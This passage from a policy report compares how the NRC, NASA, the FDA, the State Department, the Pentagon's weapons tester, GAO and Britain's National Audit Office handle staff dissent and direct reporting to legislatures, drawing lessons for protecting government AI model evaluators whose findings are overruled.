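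People who had filed cases worried mostly about whether the procedures led to a good decision, while people who had decided cases worried mostly about efficiency. Harrison called this difference the biggest challenge of the project, because the procedures had to work better and take fewer staff hours.

The 400 concerns do not show how many employees shared them, because they are a count of complaints and many of the people who raised them had volunteered. Harrison could check the complaints about delay against the agency's tracking data, which confirmed them. The tracking systems held nothing that could confirm or refute the complaints about bias, independence or the quality of reviews. Data therefore supported the managers' main complaint but not the filers', which may help to explain why later reforms went so far in one direction.

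Fear of reprisal is a separate problem. The NRC completed a study of reprisal and its chilling effect in June 2018, and the 2020 and 2023 directives both list it among the work that prompted their revisions. In Harrison's interviews, people's willingness to file also seemed to depend on how unpleasant they expected the experience to be, and a main reason they expected a bad experience was a belief that the procedures did not work. If that is right, better protection from retaliation will not be enough to get inspectors to file when they expect to lose anyway.

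Harrison's most ambitious proposal was to hire an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, to settle conflicts early and coach the people involved. The report also recommended a lighter process for minor or repeated issues. But senior managers largely agreed that the agency should not make filing harder, and that any savings should come after it had accepted a case.

The 2023 revision of the DPO directive adopted several of these ideas. It let deputies decide cases and senior advisers chair panels, and it set up a list of experts, the "Tiger Team", who can assess an issue quickly. It also added "rapid resolution", in which the program manager tries to broker an agreement before the formal review starts. It set goals of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. The directive warned against a "schedule-driven process that fails to recognize the safety significance" of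 an issue.

### The push for speed

Less than three years later, the schedule had become much more important. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear power development, required the NRC to update its dissent process so that a differing opinion would affect decisions and schedules only in proportion to its safety significance. Executive Order 14300 added general pressure for efficiency. Some outsiders supported this approach. *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, recommended that the agency hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources" and match its response to their importance for safety.

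The NRC described a first set of changes in its July 2025 report to Congress and introduced another revision in March 2026. King explained the March revision in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

| | Earlier practice | July 2025 plan | March 2026 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11 to 15 business days |
| DPO decision | Goal of 135 business days, not always met | 30 days | 11 to 21 business days |
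| DPO appeal | Up to 92 further business days, including time to file | Abolished | None announced |

Under the 2025 plan, staff should use the open-door policy and informal talks before they file anything, and the 20 or 30 days start only afterwards. So staff may now spend part of the time saved in this first stage, which nobody times.

Under the 2025 plan, a screening tool then rates each issue as low, medium or high in significance. The agency records low-rated issues and closes them with no further action. It transfers high-rated issues to another process, such as the one for urgent safety decisions. Only medium-rated issues get further review within the dissent program, to look for gaps in the rules or possible violations. King also described a screening tool in 2026, and said that issues that matter more for safety will get more resources.

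Two other changes save time. The agency now first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and the staff who review a case work on nothing else until they finish it. Previously, they reviewed cases alongside their normal jobs.

King reported two pilots, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, 87 percent less than the old average. He also said that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The pilots cannot confirm this, because he reported only how long they took. He mentioned no pilot of the new DPO process, where the cut is larger.

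### Does a short deadline hollow out dissent?

King complained that the old system was slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". The system was clearly slow, and delay hurts dissenters as well as managers, because an answer that comes a year after a decision has taken effect is of little use to someone who believes the decision is dangerous.

A slow dissent procedure would be nearly useless to AI inspectors working within the 30-day window of Executive Order 14409. A non-concurrence that took 59 business days, or almost 12 weeks, would probably end long after the model was released, while one that took 15 business days could end in time. An AI testing body that wanted a procedure for disputing draft findings would need deadlines close to the NRC's new ones.

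Some of the time savings also seem harmless. If a case used to take months because reviewers kept putting it aside for other work, giving them time to finish it doesn't lower the quality of the review. Non-concurrence suits a short deadline because the people involved are already working on the draft and know the subject.

The DPO's old goal of 135 business days allowed 10 for screening, 10 for rapid resolution, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for the panel's work and 30 for the decision. The panel might not have existed by day 21, which is now the latest target for a final answer. Neither the report to Congress nor King's account explains what happened to the three-person panel or to the filer's right to suggest a member. Reviewers new to a problem as hard as the earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon could hardly redo the analysis in four weeks. They would probably have to rely on the staff who know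 it best, who may well be the people whose position is in dispute.

The screening may matter more than the deadlines, because the two sides often disagree about significance itself. Peck thought the new faults called the plant's safety into question, and the officials above him thought an existing evaluation covered them. If the person rating the issue shares management's view, the issue is rated "low" and the case ends before anyone examines the argument. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if she believed a model had crossed a danger threshold and her superiors saw a marginal result.

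Appeals could catch a wrong rating, so abolishing them is harder to defend. The NRC justified the change by pointing out that staff had submitted 63 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2008 and appealed 25, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome. The agency did not name that case. It concluded that appeals took more resources than they were worth.

The same numbers would appear if the first decisions were nearly always right, or if executive directors were reluctant to overrule their own office heads. Office heads may also have decided more carefully because they knew someone could reverse their decisions, and the statistics would not show that benefit. With only 25 cases, even if they are treated as a random sample, a single success is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from almost zero to about one in five.

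The old appeal was weak because it never left the chain of command, which ends with commissioners who have themselves lost their protection against dismissal. But it did put the case before someone other than the head of the office being challenged. The NRC could restore much of that benefit with a small change, by letting filers contest a "low" rating before someone from another office.

The faster non-concurrence process looks like an improvement, as long as the objection still goes to everyone who has to sign. But the faster DPO process seems worse for the rare filer with a serious and complicated case, unless the other processes that take over high-rated issues give that person a comparable hearing.

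### What ten cases a year cannot show

King put the number of formal cases at about ten a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. An NRC poster charting non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 uses a scale that runs up to 25 a year, which suggests that filings were once more common. If they have declined, staff may be settling more disagreements in conversation, or they may have stopped bothering to file. Harrison found wide agreement inside the agency that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and that nobody can measure how many disputes end informally. The count also leaves out inspectors who soften their wording without telling anyone.

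The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. The procedures do have some value even when the filer loses, since Congress can request the file. But if the agency values the hearing itself, it can call the program a success whatever the results are.

The figures the NRC gave Congress cover only appeals of differing professional opinions (DPOs). They leave out DPOs that succeeded at the first decision and drafts that changed because of dissent, so readers can't calculate from them how often NRC dissenters get their way. The agency may already have better evidence in its non-concurrence forms. Each cover sheet records whether the employee ended up agreeing, kept objecting, or kept objecting after winning some changes to the document, and whether the agency withdrew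 the document. A yearly count of these outcomes would show how often dissent changes a draft, which is probably its main effect.

Even good statistics would take a long time to show whether the 2026 deadlines are too short. With ten cases a year, of which perhaps one or two raise a concern that is both serious and correct, a hurried review could miss something important while the averages still looked excellent.

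## How do NASA, the FDA and the State Department handle dissent?

NRC staff who file a differing professional opinion usually get their answer from the office they are challenging. By contrast, NASA gives engineers and safety staff a reporting line separate from the managers who run missions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets reviewers record their disagreement in a decision's official file, and the State Department lets diplomats write directly to its leaders.

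### NASA's separate chain for safety

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers who wanted images of the damage could not get managers to request them. The managers had a schedule to keep, could waive technical requirements, and paid for much of the safety work on their own program.

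The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority in its *CAIB recommendations* (2003). The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to the text published by Spaceflight Now.

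NASA built a milder system. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explained that the agency first planned a system of "warrant holders" inspired by the Navy's submarine safety program. It then moved towards Goddard's existing arrangement, in which engineering and safety staff work on projects but answer to their own superiors.

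NASA (2024) set out the details in an interim directive with a one-year term. Technical authority passes from the administrator, who heads the agency, through the chief engineer or the chief of safety to the directors of NASA's centers, and then to named people on each project. A third chain covers health and medicine. The people who hold this authority are funded from outside the project's budget, and their own center's management signs their performance appraisals. The project manager therefore can't cut their pay or lower their appraisal ratings, but must agree to the appointment of the project's lead engineering authority.

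When a decision leaves some safety risk, the responsible technical authorities must formally concur on technical grounds. If the risk is to people, the astronauts or their representatives must also consent to it, and the manager must accept it in their own name. These requirements give objectors at NASA more say than a dissenter has at the NRC. But the directive also lets a manager who disagrees with a technical authority "proceed at risk" during the dispute, as long as the manager informs the next level up on both sides.

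Anyone on a NASA team can start a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and the likely consequences. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In urgent cases they can present it orally and document it afterwards. Management has to record its decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal up to the administrator. A center director can also ask for a faster route to the administrator.

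Hyde and colleagues expect technical authorities to seek out dissenters, guide them through the procedure and explain their reasoning to the project manager. They also expect a dissenter to bring a well-supported, data-driven argument. That is reasonable when the dispute is about a valve that engineers can test on the ground, but it would be harder for an AI evaluator whose complaint is that the developer allowed too little testing to produce the data.

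### What the Starliner inquiry found

In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. The crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for about two months over whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

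Two official accounts of that argument conflict. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up to advise NASA, had followed the decision closely and praised the agency in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The panel concluded that the technical authorities "had an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the flight was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it wasn't.

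NASA's own investigators drew on 66 interviews for the section on organizational problems in their February 2026 Starliner report, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe. The investigators wrote that technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored, in a passage quoted by Roberto (2026) in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*. One interviewee remembered people saying "Why bother?" because the person in charge had already picked a direction. Witnesses also described yelling in meetings and people berating safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

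The investigators' account of how dissenters were treated is probably more reliable, because they asked engineers as well as senior managers, and asked them after the pressure had eased. The panel relied heavily on its own observation and on conversations with leaders. But the panel was right that NASA made the safe choice. Another thruster failed during the uncrewed return, and if its only backup had also failed, a crew on board would have died.

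The separate chain may have contributed to that choice. The investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the decision, and engineers who answered only to the program would have been less likely to get it. But the chain did not prevent NASA's earlier mistake of accepting the risk of thruster trouble before launch without settling whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted in an agency statement that the goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

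By its next report, in February 2026, the panel had become more worried. NASA listed technical authority among the challenges the panel had identified. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) gives the panel's conditions for making technical authority work: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources, and continued support from leaders. Changing an organization chart meets only some of these conditions.

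### The FDA's decision file

When the FDA makes a significant decision, such as whether a company may sell a drug in the United States, its regulations (section 10.70) require the administrative file to show important differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. An employee who worked on the matter may also add a memorandum of their own views to the file.

Congress added further protections in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Once a scientific review of a drug application is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may change it. A manager who disagrees must say so in a separate document. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must also publish the review documents within 30 days, after removing trade secrets. The law does not protect drafts, so a manager can still pressure a reviewer before the review is final.

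If the disagreement continues, staff can use the FDA's scientific dispute process. The part of the agency where the dispute arose tries to settle it first. An employee can then appeal to a board chaired by the agency's chief scientist. The board mainly examines whether the dispute was handled properly, and it advises the FDA commissioner.

### Eteplirsen

The best-known appeal concerned eteplirsen, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, and the drug was supposed to help them make it. The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" if a drug's effect on a marker such as dystrophin is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must later confirm that benefit. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 boys. In another study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of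 normal.

An outside advisory committee narrowly voted against Sarepta's drug in April 2016, and most of the FDA's reviewers agreed. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the neurology reviewers, the statisticians, the clinical pharmacologists and the office above the neurology division all thought Sarepta had not shown that the drug worked at the dose studied. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, overruled them.

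Ellis Unger, who headed the office above the neurology division, appealed on July 18. He set out his case in 27 pages in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016). He thought dystrophin would have to reach about 10 percent of normal to change the course of the disease, while Woodcock rejected any such minimum, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Unger also objected to how she had reached her decision. BioPharma Dive reported that she had met patient groups six to 12 times very early in the review, and that senior staff believed her involvement had chilled scientific debate.

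The review board's chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, wrote to Commissioner Robert Califf on August 8 in a memo published with FDA's *Summary Review* (2016). She relayed the concerns about Woodcock's role and warned that approval might encourage other companies to apply before they had done the research, but the board could only advise.

Califf deferred to Woodcock on September 16. He said that he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. The FDA approved the drug three days later and required another trial.

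The process took 60 days from appeal to decision, compared with 14 months for Michael Peck's dissent at the NRC, and the drug stayed off the market in the meantime. Outsiders could read both sides' arguments afterward. But Califf's reason for deferring would apply to nearly any technical dispute that reaches the head of an agency. An appeal is much less useful if the person hearing it thinks the official being challenged knows the subject better.

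Later events supported Unger's position more than Woodcock's. Sarepta did not run the confirmatory trial on time, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. After the FDA had given five treatments for the disease accelerated approval, the consumer group Public Citizen noted that none had shown a convincing benefit over a placebo. Woodcock had based her decision on the expectation that evidence of a benefit would come, though its absence does not prove that eteplirsen is useless.

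### Vioxx

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, took his warning about the painkiller Vioxx to Congress, as federal employees have a legal right to do. He had led a study that linked high doses of the drug, made by Merck, to heart attacks. On November 18, 2004, he told the Senate Finance Committee that a senior FDA manager had suggested he change his conclusions because the agency was not contemplating a warning about high doses. If his account is right, the manager was trying to weaken a finding to fit a policy. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The FDA's leaders disputed his account.

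Graham's testimony got far more attention than a memo in a file would have, but it came too late for people who had taken Vioxx, which Merck had withdrawn seven weeks earlier. The 2007 ban on altering final reviews would not have helped him, because it covers reviews of drug applications and he was studying a drug already on sale. A similar gap would matter in AI, because testers may discover a danger months after a model's release.

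### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, when many American diplomats opposed the war in Vietnam. It handles disagreements about foreign policy, which often can't be settled by a test. Under the department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) rules, US citizen employees can use it to disagree on substantive policy and should receive "serious, high-level review and response". The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, passes the message to the department's leaders and prepares the reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisal, and anyone who retaliates is subject to discipline. The policy stays in force while the dissent is under review.

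On July 13, 2021, 23 employees of the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable through the State Department's Dissent Channel, warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on August 15, before the shorter of the two normal reply times had passed. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read and answered the cable, and he told Congress that it had informed his thinking.

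The Wall Street Journal revealed the cable four days after Kabul fell. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed it, and Blinken resisted, arguing that staff would stop writing candidly if Congress could read their dissents. He let members see it, with the signers' names hidden, only after the committee threatened to hold him in contempt. That seems a sensible compromise, but it came nearly two years after the cable could have changed anything.

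The ban on reprisal has limits too. In January 2017 about 1,000 State Department staff signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and drafts reached the press before they submitted it. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. The department can discipline an ambassador who punishes a dissenter, but its rules can hardly be enforced against the president's staff.

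The channel still existed on paper in 2026. A copy of a section of the State Department's manual saved that May mentions it and exempts its messages from the review that public statements need. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body, had honored ten people for recently using the channel to dissent from decisions on foreign aid. The journal said those decisions were still doing damage, so the dissent evidently did not reverse them. The association had also lost its status as a union. In the autumn, The Foreign Service Journal reported 43 substantive changes to the manual's personnel rules, all made without official consultation. Dissenters now have less organized support if the department stops answering them, though none of this proves that it has.

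### How the three compare

| | Who hears the dissent | Can it halt a decision? | Do outsiders see it? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Mission managers and technical authorities, level by level up to the administrator | Sometimes, by withholding concurrence, though a manager may proceed at risk | Not routinely | Oral in urgent cases, with no fixed deadline |
| FDA | The drug center, then a review board and the commissioner | No veto, though approval of eteplirsen waited for the appeal | Often, after approval | 60 days for the eteplirsen appeal |
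| State Department | Policy Planning Staff and the department's leaders | No | Officially no, but cables leak | Normally 30 to 60 working days |

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes channels that report dissent to leaders from channels that try to resolve it. The State Department's channel is the first kind, and the technical procedures at NASA and the FDA are the second. POGO found few public cases of any dissent channel changing a policy. Successes may be harder to see than failures, since a manager who quietly gives way creates no scandal.

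### What would suit model testing

Of these procedures, only NASA's urgent one would work if a model were due for release in three days. An evaluator and her manager could agree on the facts in the morning, then take their disagreement to a more senior official that afternoon and notify the level above. A testing body that copied this procedure should also require a written version, perhaps within one working day, because an unrecorded oral dissent is easy to deny.

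A manager's freedom to proceed at risk should depend on whether anyone can undo the decision. That freedom is easier to defend if the developer could still take the model down. For a model whose weights will be public, officials should settle the dispute before they clear it.

NASA's concurrence rule would also do less at CAISI than it does at NASA, because CAISI cannot block a release. An evaluator who refused to concur could at most stop the government from telling other agencies or the public that the model had passed. To do even that, the evaluator would need some independence from the people who manage CAISI's agreements with developers. NASA's approach would be to fund evaluators separately and have someone other than those managers appraise their work.

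The FDA's ban on altering final reviews looks like the easiest feature to copy, and it adds no delay. In the earlier example, the evaluator's review would keep the word "passes", and a superior who preferred "approaches" would have to explain why in a separate memo. The evaluator would need the right to declare her review final, because otherwise a manager could keep it in draft until after the release. The review could be published later, with dangerous details removed. An appeal should go to someone who understands model testing and did not make the original decision, since a commerce secretary would have even more reason to defer than Califf did.

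The Dissent Channel is too slow for a dispute over a test result. It would suit objections to standing policies, such as the June 2026 order to stop publishing assessments or a decision to raise a danger threshold. Such policies remain in force for months, so a reply after 30 working days could still make a difference.

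## Can inspectors report directly to a legislature?

At the NRC, NASA, the FDA and the State Department, the last person who can hear an official's dissent is a presidential appointee. Reporting a finding to Congress takes it outside that chain of command. Congress requires certain officials to send it reports that no superior has cleared, gives federal employees a right to talk to its members, and has its own audit agency.

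### The Taxpayer Advocate

One of the strictest direct-reporting clauses in US law covers the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), helps people in disputes with the agency and identifies what it keeps getting wrong. The Treasury secretary appoints the Advocate, who answers to the IRS commissioner, according to PolicyRisk's copy of the tax code. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Full Report* explains that the Advocate must send two reports a year straight to the tax committees of the House and Senate. The law, as quoted by the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2023), requires the reports to go "without any prior review or comment from" the commissioner, the Treasury secretary or other named officials.

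The clause rules out comments as well as approval. A superior who may only comment can still delay a report, and an official whose budget depends on that superior may treat a comment as an order. The tax code also makes the reports harder to ignore by requiring the Advocate to list the problems the IRS has not acted on, state how long each has gone without action, and identify the official responsible.

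The main weakness for AI testing is the reporting schedule. The Advocate's reports are due at the end of June and December, and a developer could release a model and replace it between reports. Like the FDA's ban on altering final reviews, the clause also doesn't protect drafts.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The closest parallel to a government model tester is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after reports that the officials buying weapons had conflicts of interest in overseeing the tests. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and may dismiss them, but must tell Congress why.

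The office's founding statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the Director and staff independent of everyone in the department who buys weapons. They can see any department records they consider necessary. Each January the Director sends a report to Congress and the defense secretary at the same time. The Army, Navy and Air Force may comment on the draft, but the Director sets the deadline, prints their comments in an appendix, and can issue the report without any comments that are late. This is a good way to handle honest disagreement, because a service that thinks a test was flawed can explain why in the same report without being able to change the finding.

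A second statute, as given in PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, requires the Director to report whether the testing of a major weapon was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defense committees of Congress receive the report "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary does, though the secretary may attach comments. The department cannot make its final decision to begin full production until the committees have the report.

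The secretary, like a manager at the FDA, can disagree only in a separate document. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon that failed its tests, but it can't decide to do so until Congress has had a chance to learn of the failure.

That last rule is harder to apply to AI, because the Pentagon is the customer and can delay its own purchase, while an AI developer needs no government decision before it releases a model. But the government does make some decisions about models, such as the June 2026 directive restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Congress could require that committees receive the testers' results before such a decision. The weapons statute also has a workable alternative for emergencies, which requires the report to follow "as soon as practicable" if the department puts a weapon into use early.

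### What the tester's findings changed

The office started badly. *Weapons Testing* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined six weapons and found that the tester had some effect on testing but "minimal impact on major production decisions".

Nine years later, GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reported improvement. It studied 13 weapons and concluded that the office had made tests more realistic and thorough. For the Javelin, an antitank missile, the office required soldiers to carry the weapon a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed restraining pin, which the Army redesigned. The Air Force wanted to put off a mass parachute drop from its C-17 transport plane until after the decision on full production. The office insisted on doing it first, and the drop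 showed that turbulence behind planes flying in close formation could make parachutes collapse.

GAO called the office's independence, and the authority to report to Congress that came with it, "the foundation of its effectiveness". The case studies support this only in part. The Javelin and C-17 problems came to light because the office could demand more testing, largely through the Director's power to approve test plans. Fear of a bad report to Congress may have made the services more willing to agree, but GAO wrote that nobody could quantify this deterrent effect. GAO also works for Congress, so it has some reason to favor reporting to Congress.

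The military services have long complained that the testing office asks for too much, but serious disputes were rarer than the complaints might suggest. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the office oversaw 454 programs over five years, and service officials could name 42 with significant disputes. GAO examined ten of these and found that the office had valid concerns in every one. Most of the ten disputes cost little to settle, but those over a destroyer and the F-35 fighter added hundreds of millions of dollars.

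### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

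The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show how quickly the office changed:

| | Before the order | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | Not given |

Other staff counts differ, including a congressional letter's starting figure of 126 civilian posts. GAO also found that several factors contributed to the shorter oversight list, so the staff cuts do not fully explain it.

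The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, or kinds of weapons they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped work on a support contract. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. This was the judgment of people who had just lost many of their colleagues, and GAO did not link any particular faulty weapon to the cuts. But an office that lost half its civilian posts probably could not test as thoroughly as before.

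The order did not change the Director's duty to report to Congress. A reporting clause protects an office's reports, but it does little to help an office with too few people to write them. CAISI's small budget would be at least as easy to cut.

Congress responded in December 2025 with a law that requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The same law also weakened the office by creating a separate testing route for some programs, including new software programs, that exempts them from the usual operational test before full production. On this route the Director cannot insist on approving a test in advance, but gets unrestricted access to the raw data for as long as the program lasts. For software that changes every few weeks, continuous access may be more useful than one large test, and an AI testing law could borrow the idea. The drawback is that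 no decision has to wait for the Director's report.

In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained that the department was not meeting the new funding requirement and had still not justified the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

They also objected when the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30, 2026, a change recorded by POGO (2026). A defense official said the links were removed because adversaries could use AI to build a detailed profile of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Years earlier, the office had withheld unclassified details of 22 programs from the public version of its annual report, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Congress amended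 the law later in 2022 to require a version that anyone could read.

That worry is reasonable for future reports, because AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts. But it is a weak reason to hide reports that any foreign government could have copied years ago, and POGO has since put them back online. Congress can still obtain the reports whatever happens to the website. A duty to report to committees would have given Congress the same access to the assessments of a CAISI barred from publishing them.

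### The right to talk to Congress

The Taxpayer Advocate and the weapons tester speak for their offices, but an evaluator whose own director has softened a finding needs a personal right to inform Congress. Section 7211 of the federal civil service code gives employees that right. It dates from 1912, when Congress responded to orders by Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft that barred employees from approaching Congress without permission. Under the section, employees' right to give information to Congress, a committee or a single member "may not be interfered with or denied". They do not have to allege a crime or even misconduct.

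Section 7211 sets no penalty for a manager who violates it, so Congress added one to its annual spending laws. These laws forbid using federal money to pay an official who prevents another employee from communicating with Congress, or who tries or threatens to. The ban applies whether the employee or the member of Congress started the conversation.

Its best-known test involved Richard Foster, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. In 2003 Congress was debating whether Medicare should pay for prescription drugs. President Bush and Republican leaders had set a limit of $400 billion over ten years, and Congress's budget office put the cost at $395 billion. Foster's estimates were far higher. In June the agency's head, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire Foster if he gave the estimates to Democrats, according to Roll Call's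 *Scully's Salary* (2004).

Foster kept the numbers to himself. The House passed its first version of the bill that month by a single vote, and the final version in November by 220 to 215. Two months later the administration published an estimate of $534 billion. McKnight's *Federal report* put the gap between the withheld estimate and the figures lawmakers had received at $130 billion. Some conservative Republicans had said they would oppose anything above the limit, so withholding the estimate may well have decided the vote.

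The government's lawyers disagreed about whether Scully had done anything illegal. In May 2004 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that he could lawfully order Foster to hold back the estimates. It argued that the president must be able to control what subordinates send to Congress, and that the spending ban would be unconstitutional if it took that control away.

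GAO reached the opposite conclusion in September. Its legal opinion, *Department of Health and Human Services*, used facts gathered by the department's inspector general and found that Scully's threats had triggered the ban. GAO would not treat a law as unconstitutional when no court had done so. Government Executive's *GAO* (2004) reported that the department should therefore try to recover his salary. But Scully had already left to become a lobbyist, and GAO had no power to collect the money.

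No court settled the dispute, so both opinions still stand. Members of Congress continued to use GAO's opinion. For example, the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2011) cited it in a letter to the federal firearms agency about employees who had contacted Congress.

Foster's case suggests that the right is most useful to people who don't need it urgently. In GAO's reading, the law was on his side, and a separate statute allowed his removal only for cause. He still obeyed the order, and the penalty came up only after the vote. An AI evaluator would be in a weaker position. Section 7211 refers to employees, so it may not cover a contractor or someone on loan from a company, and the evaluator's numbers might be classified or belong to a developer.

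### A watchdog that works for Congress

An inspecting body could also belong to the legislature, as GAO does. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. By law, GAO can demand records from federal agencies and sue an agency that refuses. The White House can block such a suit over some material, including internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially harm the government's work. A judge dismissed GAO's 2002 suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing to sue. Congress passed a law in 2017 to reinforce GAO's right to sue.

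The Constitution limits what a legislative agency can do with its findings. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law that let the comptroller general determine spending cuts the president then had to carry out. The Court held that deciding how to apply a law is an executive job, which Congress may not give to an official it can remove. A legislative agency can therefore investigate and report, but it cannot execute the law.

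A congressional AI tester could measure a model's ability to break into networks but could not order the developer to delay its release. CAISI has no such power either, so a congressional tester would be little weaker in this respect. Access is a bigger problem, because GAO has the power to obtain agencies' records but not private companies' unreleased models. Developers also have more reason to cooperate with the executive branch, which controls exports and signs contracts, than with GAO.

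GAO looks more useful as an auditor of the testers. It could request both an evaluator's draft and the version the agency sent out, then compare them, which outsiders cannot do. An agency might resist by calling the edits internal deliberations, so a law on AI testing should explicitly give GAO access to the drafts.

GAO is itself in a delicate position, with no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025. Orice Williams Brown has led the agency since then as acting head, according to GAO's *Comptroller General*, and still had that title on the organization chart that GAO (2026) issued in June. A bipartisan commission recommends candidates for the permanent job, but the president makes the nomination. Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called this an oddity that has troubled some GAO veterans, especially given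 President Trump's hostility to congressional investigators. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) urged Republican senators to settle the matter before the November election because the choice would shape oversight for 15 years.

Legislatures can also defund their own expert advisers. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and closed it in 1995 by cutting off its money.

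### Britain's auditor and the written direction

The British government has less influence over who audits it. The head of the National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons who serves a single ten-year term. The prime minister proposes a candidate but needs the agreement of the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, who is by convention an opposition member. The office examines whether departments spent money well and reports to Parliament. It may not question the merits of a policy's objectives, which are for ministers to decide.

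Britain also has a procedure for when a minister overrules an official. The top civil servant in each department is its "accounting officer", personally answerable to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the officer thinks is improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer must ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the officer has to comply. The exchange goes to the National Audit Office, and the government normally publishes it.

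In April 2022, the Home Office's top official, Matthew Rycroft, wrote that he could not show that the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was good value for money, because there was not enough evidence that it would deter others from crossing the English Channel. Home Secretary Priti Patel replied with a letter directing him to go ahead, and the government published both letters within days. Rycroft's assessment of the evidence stood unchanged, and Patel took responsibility for the decision. Overruled findings by AI inspectors should be handled the same way.

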